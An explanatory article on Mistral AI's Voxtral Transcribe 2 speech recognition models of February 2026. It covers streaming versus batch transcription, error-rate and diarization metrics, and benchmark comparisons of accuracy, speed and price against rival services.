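# Voxtral Transcribe 2: Mistral's speech recognition models of February 2026

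## Speech recognition and the February 2026 release

Voxtral Transcribe 2 is a pair of speech recognition models that the French company Mistral AI released on 4 February 2026. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 transcribes finished recordings, while Voxtral Realtime transcribes speech as a person is talking. Through Mistral's API, the first costs $0.003 per minute of audio and the second $0.006. Both support the 13 languages listed in Mistral's launch announcement, *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026): English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Portuguese, Russian, German, Japanese, Korean, Italian and Dutch.

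Some users will care more about who may run the model than about its price. Mistral published the weights of Voxtral Realtime, the roughly four billion learned numbers (parameters) that make up the model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download them and transcribe on their own machine. Mini Transcribe V2 is closed. Customers can reach it only through the API, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat and a test page, according to The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition at $0.003 per minute*. "Mini" on its own could mean either model, because the open model's official name is Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026).

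Mistral released its first Voxtral models on 15 July 2025. They could transcribe a recording and answer questions about it, while the two February 2026 models only transcribe. Mistral released Voxtral 3, which covers more than 50 languages, on 20 October 2026. It includes no downloadable model, according to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review of the launch.

### Recordings and live speech

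Batch transcription, which researchers also call offline transcription, converts a finished recording to text, so all of the audio is available from the start. Streaming transcription produces text while the audio is still arriving, which live captions and voice assistants need. Streaming is harder because the model has to produce text before it has received the rest of the audio.

The words "hijack" and "hygiene" can sound identical up to the end of the "j". In *Predictive Neural Computations Support Spoken Word Recognition*, Wang, Sohoglu and colleagues (2021) tested when listeners could tell such pairs apart. They edited recordings so that the shared openings were acoustically identical, played 20 people increasingly long slices of each word, and asked which of two written words each slice came from. The listeners did no better than chance on the opening alone. They did far better with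 another 75 milliseconds of sound, and became confident between 75 and 150 milliseconds after the words diverged.

This difficulty arises constantly in streaming, because people speak three or four words a second, but not in batch transcription, where the rest of the word is already in the file. Waiting for the word to end helps, but it isn't always clear where the end is. Clear breaks in fluent speech fall more often inside words than between them, and "catalog", an example from *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model*, contains "cat" and "log" and could even be the three words "cat a log". Sometimes the system also needs the next word. "Their" and "there" sound the same, and a noun or verb that follows helps tell them apart.

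Many streaming services transcribe speech early and correct it later. They send partial transcripts, which may still change, and then final ones, which do not. *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the test protocol of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that measures AI services, scores the two separately. Voxtral Realtime instead holds every word back for a fixed time and writes it once. The user sets the delay, which Mistral advertised as going below 200 milliseconds. A longer delay gives the model more audio to work with but lengthens the wait for the transcript.

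Developers can also build a streaming system with little extra work by feeding audio to a batch model in short pieces. In *Voxtral Realtime*, Mistral's technical report on the open model, Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this works at moderate delays. But they argue that a batch model is trained with access to later audio, so streaming creates a mismatch with its training that grows as the pieces get shorter. Mistral therefore trained Voxtral Realtime for streaming from the start.

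### Whisper and the first Voxtral

Most of the comparisons in Mistral's reports include Whisper, an open-weights model that OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, including about 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

Whisper has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes 30 seconds of audio, represented as a table of the sound's strength in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for every 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on the sound both before and after it, but a streaming system doesn't have the later sound yet. The decoder then produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the encoder's vectors and the tokens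 already written.

The decoder is a kind of language model, a program that predicts likely text, with sound as extra evidence. This helps a great deal when the audio is unclear, but it can also produce plausible errors. Early versions of Whisper tended to add names for the speakers that were almost always wrong. The model had learned to do this from transcripts on the internet, many of which include the speaker's name, though thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. Radford and colleagues removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

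The first Voxtral models kept Whisper's encoder but replaced its decoder with a much larger one, an existing Mistral text model. According to *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral's technical report, Voxtral Mini used Ministral 3B and Voxtral Small used Mistral Small 3.1. The full models had 4.7 billion and 24.3 billion parameters, respectively. A small adapter between the encoder and decoder merged every four vectors into one, reducing the encoder's output from 50 vectors a second to 12.5.

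The adapter let the models take longer audio. The decoder had room for about 32,000 tokens, and each audio vector takes the space of one token. At 12.5 vectors a second, 40 minutes of audio takes up 30,000 tokens, which leaves a little room for text. At the encoder's original rate, audio would have filled the decoder's capacity in under 11 minutes. Mistral gave the limit as 40 minutes for questions about a recording and 30 for plain transcription, according to The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open-source speech model with lower costs*.

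Mistral released the weights of Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small under Apache 2.0. It trained a third model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe, only to transcribe speech. Slator's *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* mentions published weights for the first two models but not for the third. The closed model of February 2026 is the successor to Voxtral Mini Transcribe, so Mistral didn't close anything that had been open. The February release also introduced an open model built for live speech. Language coverage grew from nine languages to 13, according to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post of December 2026.

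### Counting errors

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, or WER. A person first prepares a correct transcript, the reference. The tester then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one text into the other and divides it by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of words missing from the model's text, I the number of words it added, and N the number of words in the reference. In Artificial Analysis' example, the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "cat is on the big mat". The first "the" is missing, "sat" has become "is", and "big" has been added. That makes three errors against six reference words, a WER of 50%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. WER also weights all words equally, so a missing "not" counts the same as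 a missing "the", even though the "not" would matter more to a doctor reading the transcript.

A worse problem is that two correct transcripts of the same speech can differ. One person writes "colour" and "twenty-five", another "color" and "25", and a naive count would treat both as mistakes. Testers therefore put both texts through a normalizer, a set of rewriting rules, before comparing them. The most common one came with Whisper. For English, it removes capitals and punctuation, deletes "um" and "uh", expands contractions, and changes number words to digits and British spellings to American ones. On several test sets, Radford and colleagues saw the measured error rate fall by as much as half from this step alone. They warned that the rules might be biased towards Whisper's style because they had written them while looking at its output.

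For languages other than English, the Whisper rules do little more than remove punctuation and capitals, because Radford and colleagues, as they admitted, didn't know enough about those languages to do better. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) measured the effect in Polish by comparing two transcripts of the same parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in words and one with numbers in digits. Scored against each other, the transcripts had a WER of 2.17%, which fell to zero after Kacprzak and Fraś applied number rules for Polish.

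This can change which system scores better. In another of their tests, on Polish speeches from the European Parliament, Whisper scored 7.85% against a reference with numbers in words. A prompt that made it spell numbers out lowered this to 7.52%. After Kacprzak and Fraś normalized the numbers in both the reference and the output, plain Whisper did better, with 6.97% against 7.23% for the prompted version. The prompted version had looked better only because it wrote numbers the way the reference did. The problem also affects English. If the reference has "It's twelve twenty-five" and the model writes "It's 12:25", Whisper's English normalization rules turn the time into "1225" in one text and "12 25" in the other, so a perfect transcript gets a WER of 66%.

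Artificial Analysis has added its own rules for items such as clock times and phone numbers, but it still counts errors in symbols that carry meaning, such as the dollar sign in "$50". Its tests are in English, which is only one of Voxtral's 13 languages. In the other twelve, a gap of about a point between two systems is somewhat suspect unless the tester says how numbers were handled. Mistral published its own multilingual normalizer in December 2026.

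Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so there is no obvious word count to divide by. Testers count characters instead and report a character error rate (CER). CER and WER scores aren't comparable. A model that writes "the cat sit" for "the cat sat" gets one word in three wrong but only one letter in nine. Liu and colleagues use CER for Chinese and Japanese and WER for the other eleven languages, including Korean. Mistral switched Korean to CER for Voxtral 3, according to a note in its *Voxtral 3*, so Korean scores from the newer charts can't be compared with those from February.

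Most of Mistral's multilingual figures come from FLEURS, a public test set of people reading sentences aloud in many languages, with about three hours of speech in each. Mistral usually summarizes the results as a macro-average, the unweighted mean of the error rates for each language, so every language counts equally regardless of how many people speak it or how much audio the test set contains. For English, Mistral averages the error rates across test sets in the same way, so a short set of phone calls counts as much as a long set of audiobooks.

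One bad score can change a macro-average a lot. Liu and colleagues give Whisper an average of 8.23% on FLEURS across the 13 languages, with scores of 2.71% for Italian and 28.87% for Hindi. Without Hindi, the average is about 6.5%. The choice of languages matters just as much. Whisper large-v3 averages 15 to 16% over the 45 languages in Mistral's October 2026 chart, many of which have far less training data. For transcribing Italian phone calls, the Italian score is more useful than the average, though the people in FLEURS were reading aloud.

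## Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2: transcripts from recorded audio, with speaker labels

Besides transcribing a recording, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 can mark who was speaking and when. Researchers call the marking of speakers diarization.

### One recording through the API

On launch day, Willison published a sample request to transcribe a recording named "Pelican talk at the library.m4a". Besides the file and the model's name, it included three settings. `diarize` turned on speaker labels, `context_bias` supplied the word "Datasette", the name of a program Willison develops, and `timestamp_granularities` turned on start and end times for each segment of speech. Developers can request times for individual words instead.

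Willison also showed a minute of the same recording in Mistral's web playground. The line from 6:36 to 6:39 reads "Where right where the bluffs are steep", with the speaker's false start left in. The sample shows what the output looks like, but it doesn't test the speaker labels or the added word, because the whole minute has a single speaker icon and nobody mentions Datasette.

The API returns the transcript in segments, each with its text, start and end times in seconds, and a speaker identifier. Mistral AI's *Offline Transcription*, the guide to V2, uses a 203-second address by Barack Obama as its example. The first segment runs from 0.8 to 6.2 seconds and ends mid-sentence, so a program that makes subtitles or quotations from the segments may have to join some of them. The speaker field is empty in the example because the sample request didn't turn on diarization.

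The identifiers distinguish voices but don't include speakers' names. Mistral's current API has an option to match speakers against named voice samples supplied by the developer, according to Mistral AI's *Audio Transcriptions*. The V2 guide doesn't list this option among the model's settings.

V2 detects the language automatically. Developers can specify it for better accuracy, but the API doesn't accept that setting together with timestamps. Subtitles need timestamps, so someone subtitling a Dutch interview has to rely on automatic detection.

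### Names and technical terms

The "Datasette" setting is an example of context biasing. Developers can supply up to 100 words or phrases, which the model favours when the audio is ambiguous. Mistral's Pierre Stock told VentureBeat that this requires only a text list, with no retraining. For instance, a hospital could list its drug names, or a company could list its products.

Mistral optimised the feature for English and calls it experimental in the other twelve languages. It gave no figure in its launch announcement for how much the terms help. A model that favours "Datasette" might write it when the speaker said "data set", so a short list of words that are likely to come up seems safer than a hundred that might.

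The spelling on the list matters too. In the guide's sample output for context biasing, the transcript of Obama's address contains "farewell_address", "American_people" and "affordable_health_care", presumably because the request listed the phrases with underscores and the model copied them. The model wasn't consistent, though, and wrote "American-spirit" with a hyphen.

### Limits and present status

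V2 accepts up to three hours of audio in one request. The playground takes ten files at a time, each up to 1 GB, in common formats such as MP3 and WAV. For longer recordings, Mistral AI suggests speeding up the audio or cutting it into pieces. Speeding it up can reduce the sound quality and means correcting the timestamps afterwards. Cutting it can split a sentence and gives the model less context. With diarization on, the developer also has to match up the speakers across pieces, because the first speaker in one piece may be the second speaker in the next.

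Mistral deprecated V2 on 31 October 2026, eleven days after releasing Voxtral 3, and directs new users to Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, according to Mistral AI's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026). The page gives no shutdown date for V2. Willison's request used the name `voxtral-mini-latest`, which still refers to V2 in the V2 guide. Providers usually reassign names ending in "latest" to newer models, so anyone who needs V2 may want to check which model handles their requests.

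The replacement has some drawbacks. Mistral says it accepts up to 60 minutes of audio, a third of V2's limit. Mistral AI's *Voice*, the overview of the current models, lists segment timestamps for it but doesn't mention word timestamps. The audio and the list of context terms also share a limit of 65,536 tokens.

### What Mistral has disclosed about the design

Mistral published no technical report on V2, but it published detailed accounts of the previous model in July 2025 and the next model in December 2026. Those two models share the same basic design.

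*Voxtral*, the July 2025 report, explains several choices in the encoder, adapter and decoder. The encoder came from Whisper and uses both earlier and later sound. This suits recordings, whereas Voxtral Realtime needed an encoder that uses only past sound. The Whisper encoder processes audio in separate 30-second pieces and pads the last one to full length. Mistral tried removing the padding, which made almost no difference in English but raised the French error rate by half a percentage point, so it kept the padding.

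Mistral also chose the adapter's rate, 12.5 vectors a second, by experiment. Reducing the encoder's output to 25 or 12.5 vectors a second lowered accuracy only slightly, but reducing it to 6.25 raised the French error rate by more than a percentage point. The decoder is by far the largest part of Voxtral Mini, with 3.6 billion of the model's 4.7 billion parameters, while the encoder has 640 million.

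For training, Mistral cut recordings into short segments, each paired with its transcript, and arranged them in two patterns. In the repetition pattern, the decoder receives a segment of audio and transcribes it. In the continuation pattern, it writes the text of the following segment, which prepares it for conversation and questions. Because either output could be correct for the same audio, a marker in the input indicates which one to produce. Mistral trained Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small equally on both patterns, but trained Voxtral Mini Transcribe, the direct predecessor of V2, on repetition alone.

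Voxtral Transcribe 3 also uses only repetition, with more markers. Mistral gives the order of the sequence that its decoder works through:

1. The audio, at 12.5 vectors a second.
2. Optionally, a marker followed by the context terms.
3. The marker for repetition.
4. Optional markers that switch on language identification, timestamps and speaker labels.
5. The language, which either the user supplies or the model predicts.
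6. The text.

When a developer turns on diarization, the API inserts two optional markers, one for speakers and one for times, and the decoder then produces speaker identifiers and start and end times along with the words. Many other systems use a separate program to sort the audio by voice and then match its results to the transcript by time. In Transcribe 3, the same network produces both the words and the speaker labels, so it can use what people say as a clue to who is speaking. For example, the person who answers a question is usually not the one who asked it. The encoder handles only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so the decoder has to recognise a voice from minute two when it returns in minute 40.

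### How much of this applies to V2

V2 probably has the same three parts as the models before and after it, since Mistral is unlikely to have dropped that design for one model and then returned to it. V2's settings for speakers, times, language and context terms also correspond to the markers in Transcribe 3.

The token counts in the V2 guide support the same conclusion. For the 203-second address, the API reported 3,264 tokens in total, of which 4 were the prompt and 635 the transcript, leaving 2,625 for the audio. Padding 203 seconds to the next multiple of 30 gives 210 seconds, and 210 × 12.5 is exactly 2,625. So the model behind that sample padded and shortened its audio just as the July 2025 report describes. But Mistral may have kept a sample from the older model when it updated the guide, in which case these counts don't come from V2.

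Another sample must come from V2 or a later model, because the first Voxtral models had no context biasing. Adding a list of terms increased the prompt for the same address from 4 tokens to 70, so the terms apparently enter the model as text, as they do in Transcribe 3. Asking for segment times roughly doubled the output, from 635 tokens to 1,316, though the words barely changed. This is consistent with the decoder writing the times itself.

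Mistral has not disclosed how V2 assigns speakers, how large the model is, or which text model it started from. V2 may write the speaker labels as it transcribes, like its successor, or rely on a separate diarization program. Mistral was already using such programs in 2025 to decide where to cut its training audio.

The three-hour limit is also hard to explain. At 12.5 vectors a second, three hours of audio takes up 135,000 positions in the decoder's input, but the July 2025 models had room for about 32,000 tokens and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 has room for 65,536. Either V2 had far more room than both, or Mistral's servers split long recordings before passing them to the model. If they were split, the system would also have to match speakers across the pieces.

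### Scoring speaker labels

Ordinary word error rate doesn't count speaker errors, so a transcript can score 0% while attributing half of an interview to the wrong person. Testers can count these errors in several ways, which can give very different results for the same transcript.

Suppose Ana asks, "Did you send them the contract?" and Ben answers, "Yes, late on Friday." Ana says, "Then we can start," and Ben replies, "I still need two more days." They say 20 words, ten each. Now suppose a system transcribes every word correctly but puts "Yes, late on Friday" under Ana.

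Mistral now uses concatenated minimum-permutation WER, or cpWER. The tester joins all of Ana's words in the reference into one text and all of Ben's into another, then does the same for the system's "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". Since the system doesn't know anyone's name, the tester tries every way of pairing its speakers with the real ones and keeps the pairing with the fewest errors:

cpWER = (S + D + I, added up over all speakers, for the best pairing) / N

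The letters mean the same as in ordinary WER, with N covering all the speakers. In the example, the best pairing matches speaker 1 with Ana and speaker 2 with Ben. Ana's text has four extra words and Ben's is missing four. That makes eight errors in 20 words, a cpWER of 40%, although only four words were in the wrong place. The measure usually counts a misplaced word twice, once where it appears and once where it's missing. It also counts ordinary mishearings.

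The older and more common measure, diarization error rate (DER), uses time instead of words. Picovoice defines it as the sum of the time assigned to the wrong speaker, the time marked as speech when nobody is talking and the time when the system misses someone talking, divided by the total time. If Ben's misplaced answer lasts two seconds in a ten-second conversation, the DER is 20%.

DER works well for a program that only marks when each person speaks, but transcription services may group several sentences into a readable paragraph whose start and end times also cover the pauses. AssemblyAI, which sells a competing service, gives the example of a meeting transcript with every word correct and under the right speaker, which has a cpWER of 0% but a DER of 51.5%. In a clip from a dinner party, the output loses one guest altogether and attributes an exchange to a single person, yet the DER is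 only 15.1%, while the cpWER is 30.7%. AssemblyAI may have picked the clips to make its point, but they show that the two measures can differ widely.

Artificial Analysis uses a third measure, word diarization error rate. It compares the speaker of each word in the reference transcript with the speaker the system labels at that moment. A word counts as an error if the system labels the wrong speaker or no speaker at all. If the system labels the wrong speaker for 12 of 200 words and no speaker for another 4, the rate is 8%. Ana and Ben's conversation scores 20%, half its cpWER, because each misplaced word counts once instead of twice. A misspelled word under the right speaker doesn't count as an error, so this measure comes closest to isolating the accuracy of the speaker labels.

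### How well V2 identifies speakers

At launch, Mistral advertised "state-of-the-art" diarization and transcripts that make clear who said what and when. Its chart showed the average DER over five English test sets and a multilingual one. In October 2026, Mistral published a new comparison, this time using cpWER, and V2 came sixth out of seven systems:

| System | cpWER |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4% |
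| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6% |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 23.0% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4% |

The table matches the chart's values to its system names in the order they appear. Applying the same method to Mistral's October transcription chart agrees with the ranking the company later gave in words, so the order is very probably right. The chart's axis begins at 15%, so V2's bar is more than four times as long as Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3's, though its error rate is only about 1.7 times as high.

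V2 made about a third more errors than Scribe v2, although the launch announcement had described the two as equal in quality. The announcement made that comparison in a passage about transcription, and ElevenLabs may have improved its service between February and October. Still, at least on these recordings, someone who needed to tell speakers apart had good reason to prefer Scribe v2.

Although Mistral changed the measure, four of the five October test sets had also been in the February chart: Switchboard and CallHome, which contain telephone conversations, and two versions of the AMI meetings, one recorded through headsets and one through a single distant microphone. The fifth, AISHELL-4, contains meetings in Mandarin. To let all the services process the AMI and AISHELL-4 recordings, Mistral used 30-minute versions, so the comparison doesn't show how V2 performs on a three-hour file. Because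 the score is a macro-average, the AMI meetings count twice.

If V2 had heard every word correctly, a cpWER of 30.9% would mean that it put about 15% of the words, not 31%, under the wrong speaker. Some of the errors must be mishearings, since distant microphones and telephone lines make transcription harder, but Mistral's chart doesn't separate mishearings from speaker errors.

The average also hides differences between kinds of recording. Durmus, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) found that even the best systems' error rates varied greatly across the 13 diarization test sets they assembled. V2 may do much better than its average on a two-person interview in a quiet room, and much worse on a crowded meeting.

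These are Mistral's own measurements, made to promote V2's successor, so the company had no reason to make V2 look good, and a weak predecessor makes the new models look more impressive. A V2 score on Artificial Analysis' diarization test would be stronger evidence than the one in Mistral's chart. The test uses 97 English conversations among two to eight people, about 6.8 hours in all, most of them unpublished so that companies can't train on them. The firm doesn't tell the models how many people are talking. It scores conversations with two speakers, three or four, and five to eight separately, then averages the three results, so a service can't earn a high score by doing well only on two-person calls. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now has a diarization ranking based on this test.

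### When people talk at once

When speech overlaps, V2 "typically transcribes one speaker", according to a note in Mistral's launch announcement. The other person's words are then missing from the transcript, and correcting the speaker labels later cannot recover them.

If Ben had said "Yes, late on Friday" while Ana was still talking, and V2 had left it out, the cpWER would be 20%, half of what it was when the words appeared under Ana's name. But the omission could easily be worse for readers, who can find and move misplaced words but can't tell from the transcript that Ben answered if his words are missing.

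Mistral hasn't published a separate score for overlapping speech, so it isn't clear how much of V2's 30.9% comes from overlap. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), which predates V2 and compares systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages, found that missed speech caused the most diarization errors, followed by confusion between speakers. Both were a particular problem in recordings with many speakers. The best system in that comparison had a DER of 11.2%.

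The limitation may hardly matter for interviews in which people take turns. In meetings and arguments, people often interrupt each other, and a short "no" spoken over someone else is easy to lose. If each person has their own microphone or telephone channel, transcribing the channels separately avoids most of the problem and makes speaker labels unnecessary.

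## What Mini Transcribe V2 costs and how accurate it is against rival services

V2 launched at $0.003 per minute of audio, or $0.18 per hour. Mistral advertised it as having the lowest word error rate at the lowest price, and put that rate at about 4% on the FLEURS benchmark. It said V2 was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AssemblyAI's Universal and Deepgram's Nova. It also said V2 matched the quality of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 at one-fifth of the cost and processed audio about three times as fast.

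ElevenLabs also claimed the lowest word error rate on standard benchmarks in *Introducing Scribe v2*. It released that model on 12 January 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Using Scribe v2 on ElevenLabs API*. VentureBeat warned on the day of Mistral's launch that independent verification would take time.

Independent English tests have since supported Mistral's claims about the four named rivals. But V2 made many more errors than Scribe v2 in those tests, and all known prices for Scribe v2 are well below five times V2's.

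### About 4% on FLEURS

Mistral's technical report on the open model, *Voxtral Realtime*, includes V2 for comparison and gives its FLEURS score in each of its 13 languages. The scores are character error rates for Japanese and Chinese and word error rates for the other languages.

| Language | V2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.17% | 2.82% | 2.71% |
| Spanish | 2.63% | 3.41% | 2.81% |
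| English | 3.32% | 3.65% | 4.00% |
| German | 3.54% | 4.07% | 5.46% |
| Portuguese | 3.56% | 5.04% | 3.90% |
| Japanese | 4.14% | 9.89% | 4.97% |
| French | 4.32% | 5.84% | 5.55% |
| Russian | 4.75% | 5.30% | 5.13% |
| Dutch | 4.78% | 6.00% | 5.87% |
| Chinese | 7.30% | 15.43% | 7.94% |
| Hindi | 10.33% | 8.39% | 28.87% |
| Korean | 12.29% | 19.46% | 14.30% |
| Arabic | 13.54% | 13.99% | 15.44% |
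| Average | 5.90% | 7.95% | 8.23% |

V2's average is 5.90%, well above the advertised 4%. The caption to Mistral's launch chart explains the difference: the 4% is an average over the "top-10 languages". Mistral didn't list the ten, but the ten languages with V2's lowest error rates give the advertised figure:

(2.17 + 2.63 + 3.32 + 3.54 + 3.56 + 4.14 + 4.32 + 4.75 + 4.78 + 7.30) / 10 = 40.51 / 10 = 4.05%

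Adding Hindi, Korean and Arabic, which all exceed 10%, brings the total to 76.67, and 76.67 / 13 = 5.90%.

"Top-10" is unlikely to mean the ten most widely spoken languages, because that list would surely include Hindi and Arabic, and any ten of the 13 that include both average at least 5.2%. Swapping Chinese for Hindi would give 4.35%, which someone might still round to 4%. Every other choice gives more than 4.5%. The 4% figure is therefore accurate for V2's easier languages, but a customer with Arabic recordings should expect an error rate more than three times as high.

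On FLEURS, V2 had a lower error rate than GPT-4o mini Transcribe in every language except Hindi. Its average is about two percentage points lower, but nearly 80% of that lead comes from Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Over the other ten languages, V2 averages 5.29% and OpenAI's model 5.85%, and in six of them V2 leads by less than a point. A difference in how the two services write numbers could explain part of such a small gap. V2 looks like a much better choice than OpenAI's model for Japanese or Chinese recordings, but these scores give little reason to prefer it for Italian or German.

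The tables in *Voxtral Realtime* don't include Gemini 2.5 Flash, Universal, Nova or Scribe v2. The only ElevenLabs model they include is Scribe v2 Realtime, which transcribes live speech.

### English and Common Voice

In the same tables, V2 averaged a word error rate of 7.27% over ten sets of short English recordings and 7.11% over four sets of longer ones. GPT-4o mini Transcribe scored 7.93% and 7.97%, and Whisper 8.39% and 7.97%. On Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers record in many languages, V2 averaged 8.07%, against 12.85% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe and 14.25% for Whisper. V2's lead was much wider there than on FLEURS, though both tests use recordings of people reading aloud.

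V2's English results vary widely with the kind of recording. Its error rate was 1.60% on the easier of two sets of audiobook recordings and 12.74% on CallHome's telephone conversations. It made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini Transcribe on eight of the ten sets of short recordings and all four sets of long ones. The exceptions were speeches in the European Parliament, where the two models had nearly the same error rate, and the Switchboard telephone calls.

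Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the reference transcripts. Artificial Analysis checked the references for two public collections that Mistral also used, and its corrections changed the scores considerably.

### How Artificial Analysis tests transcription services

The word error rate that Artificial Analysis publishes, called AA-WER, comes from about eight hours of English audio in three sets:

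| Set | Contents | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech of the kind people direct at voice assistants | 250 minutes in 469 recordings | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 119 minutes in 628 recordings | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 115 minutes in 6 recordings | 25% |

Longer recordings count for more within each set. The firm then combines the three results:

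AA-WER = 0.5 × AgentTalk + 0.25 × VoxPopuli + 0.25 × Earnings22

In February 2026, for example, Scribe v2 scored 1.6% on AgentTalk, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on Earnings22. Weighted, these scores add up to 0.80 + 0.45 + 1.03, or about 2.3%. The investor calls have only a quarter of the weight but contributed almost half of the total, because Scribe v2 made far more errors on them. There are only six calls, so one unusual call can noticeably shift a model's score.

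Artificial Analysis made AgentTalk and, like most of its diarization test, keeps it private so that companies can't train on it. The firm recruited people from 17 accent groups to read scripted prompts into their own phones and computers. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. Many prompts imitate calls to customer support or instructions to a coding assistant, according to *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), so the set is a weak test of how well models transcribe interviews or lectures.

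The public datasets VoxPopuli and Earnings22 originally had many mistakes in their reference transcripts. In one parliamentary speech, the reference had "third counties" where the speaker had said "third countries", so a correct transcription counted as an error. Artificial Analysis corrected the references by hand, which lowered the average model's error rate by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22.

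In Mistral's tables, V2's error rate is 6.81% on VoxPopuli and 10.67% on short recordings from Earnings22. Mistral probably used the original reference transcripts, in which case both figures overstate V2's errors. The corrections to those transcripts also help explain why V2's AA-WER is only 3.6% when its English averages in Mistral's report are above 7%.

The firm measures speed by dividing the length of a recording by the time the service takes to return the transcript, including any network delay. A speed factor of 100 means an hour of audio takes 36 seconds. The firm converts every provider's charges into dollars per 1,000 minutes. When a company sells transcription through monthly plans, the firm uses the plan with the lowest upfront cost that can realistically cover 1,000 minutes a month.

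Artificial Analysis tests each combination of model and provider separately, and the same model's error rate can differ between providers. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 4.1% on fal.ai and 10.1% on Replicate.

### V2 in the November 2026 ranking

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave these results for V2, its main rivals and Mistral's other batch models:

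| Service | AA-WER | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 56 | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 342 | $1.67 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1% | 49 | $4.00 |
| Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 86 | $3.67 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 2.2% | 83 | $3.50 |
| Voxtral Small (2025) | 2.8% | 63 | $4.00 |
| GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 64 | $4.50 |
| **Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2** | **3.6%** | **105** | **$3.00** |
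| AssemblyAI Universal | 3.8% | 100 | $2.50 |
| Voxtral Mini (2025), run by DeepInfra | 3.8% | 52 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5% | 72 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 68 | $2.51 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 564 | $4.30 |

V2 had a lower error rate than all four services Mistral said it beat. Its lead over Universal was only 0.2 points, and a different choice of investor calls might reverse it. The other three services were about 1 to 1.5 points behind V2.

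Mistral compared V2 with models that were fairly easy to beat, though. Two weeks after the launch, Artificial Analysis was ranking newer models from two of the same companies, AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In November their error rates were 3.1% and 2.9%, both lower than V2's.

Mistral's claim about Scribe v2 doesn't hold up in English, where Mini Transcribe V2 made over 60% more errors than Scribe v2 on AA-WER. Mistral made the claim alongside its FLEURS chart, so it may be true of sentences read aloud in other languages, which AA-WER doesn't cover. But in the launch announcement, Mistral also promised the lowest error rate without limiting that to FLEURS or to particular languages.

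V2 was also less accurate in English than Voxtral Small, which Mistral had released seven months earlier. Voxtral Small scored 2.8% but cost a third more than V2. The smaller Voxtral Mini came within 0.2 points of V2, and DeepInfra, a company that hosts open models, charged a third of V2's price for it. V2 still had advantages over both, such as context biasing and support for more languages.

Universal and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cost less than V2 in November, and GPT-4o mini Transcribe cost the same. Seven entries in the full ranking were both cheaper and more accurate than V2. One of them, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, had an error rate and a price that were each a little over half of V2's.

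V2 was about 1.2 times as fast as Scribe v2, though Mistral claimed in February that it was three times as fast. This is weak evidence against Mistral's claim, because speeds depend on a provider's servers and can change without a new model. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which Microsoft's model was seven times as fast as Scribe v2, but by late November Artificial Analysis's figures put it at four times. V2 may well have been three times as fast as Scribe v2 when Mistral ran its comparison.

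### How the ranking changed after February

Artificial Analysis introduced its current test sets on 18 February 2026, two weeks after V2's release. Scribe v2 led with 2.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 2.9%, Voxtral Small with 3.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.1% and Gemini 3 Flash with 3.2%. V2 wasn't among the leaders. Whisper large-v3 scored 4.2% and Rev AI was last with 6.1%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

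The same models had slightly lower error rates in November than in February. Scribe v2 went from 2.3% to 2.2%, Voxtral Small from 3.0% to 2.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.1% to 2.9%. The drop probably came from a change in scoring rather than from better models. Artificial Analysis revised its normalizer in April and May so that more harmless differences, such as "GB" for "gigabytes", no longer counted as errors, which made a low error rate slightly easier to achieve.

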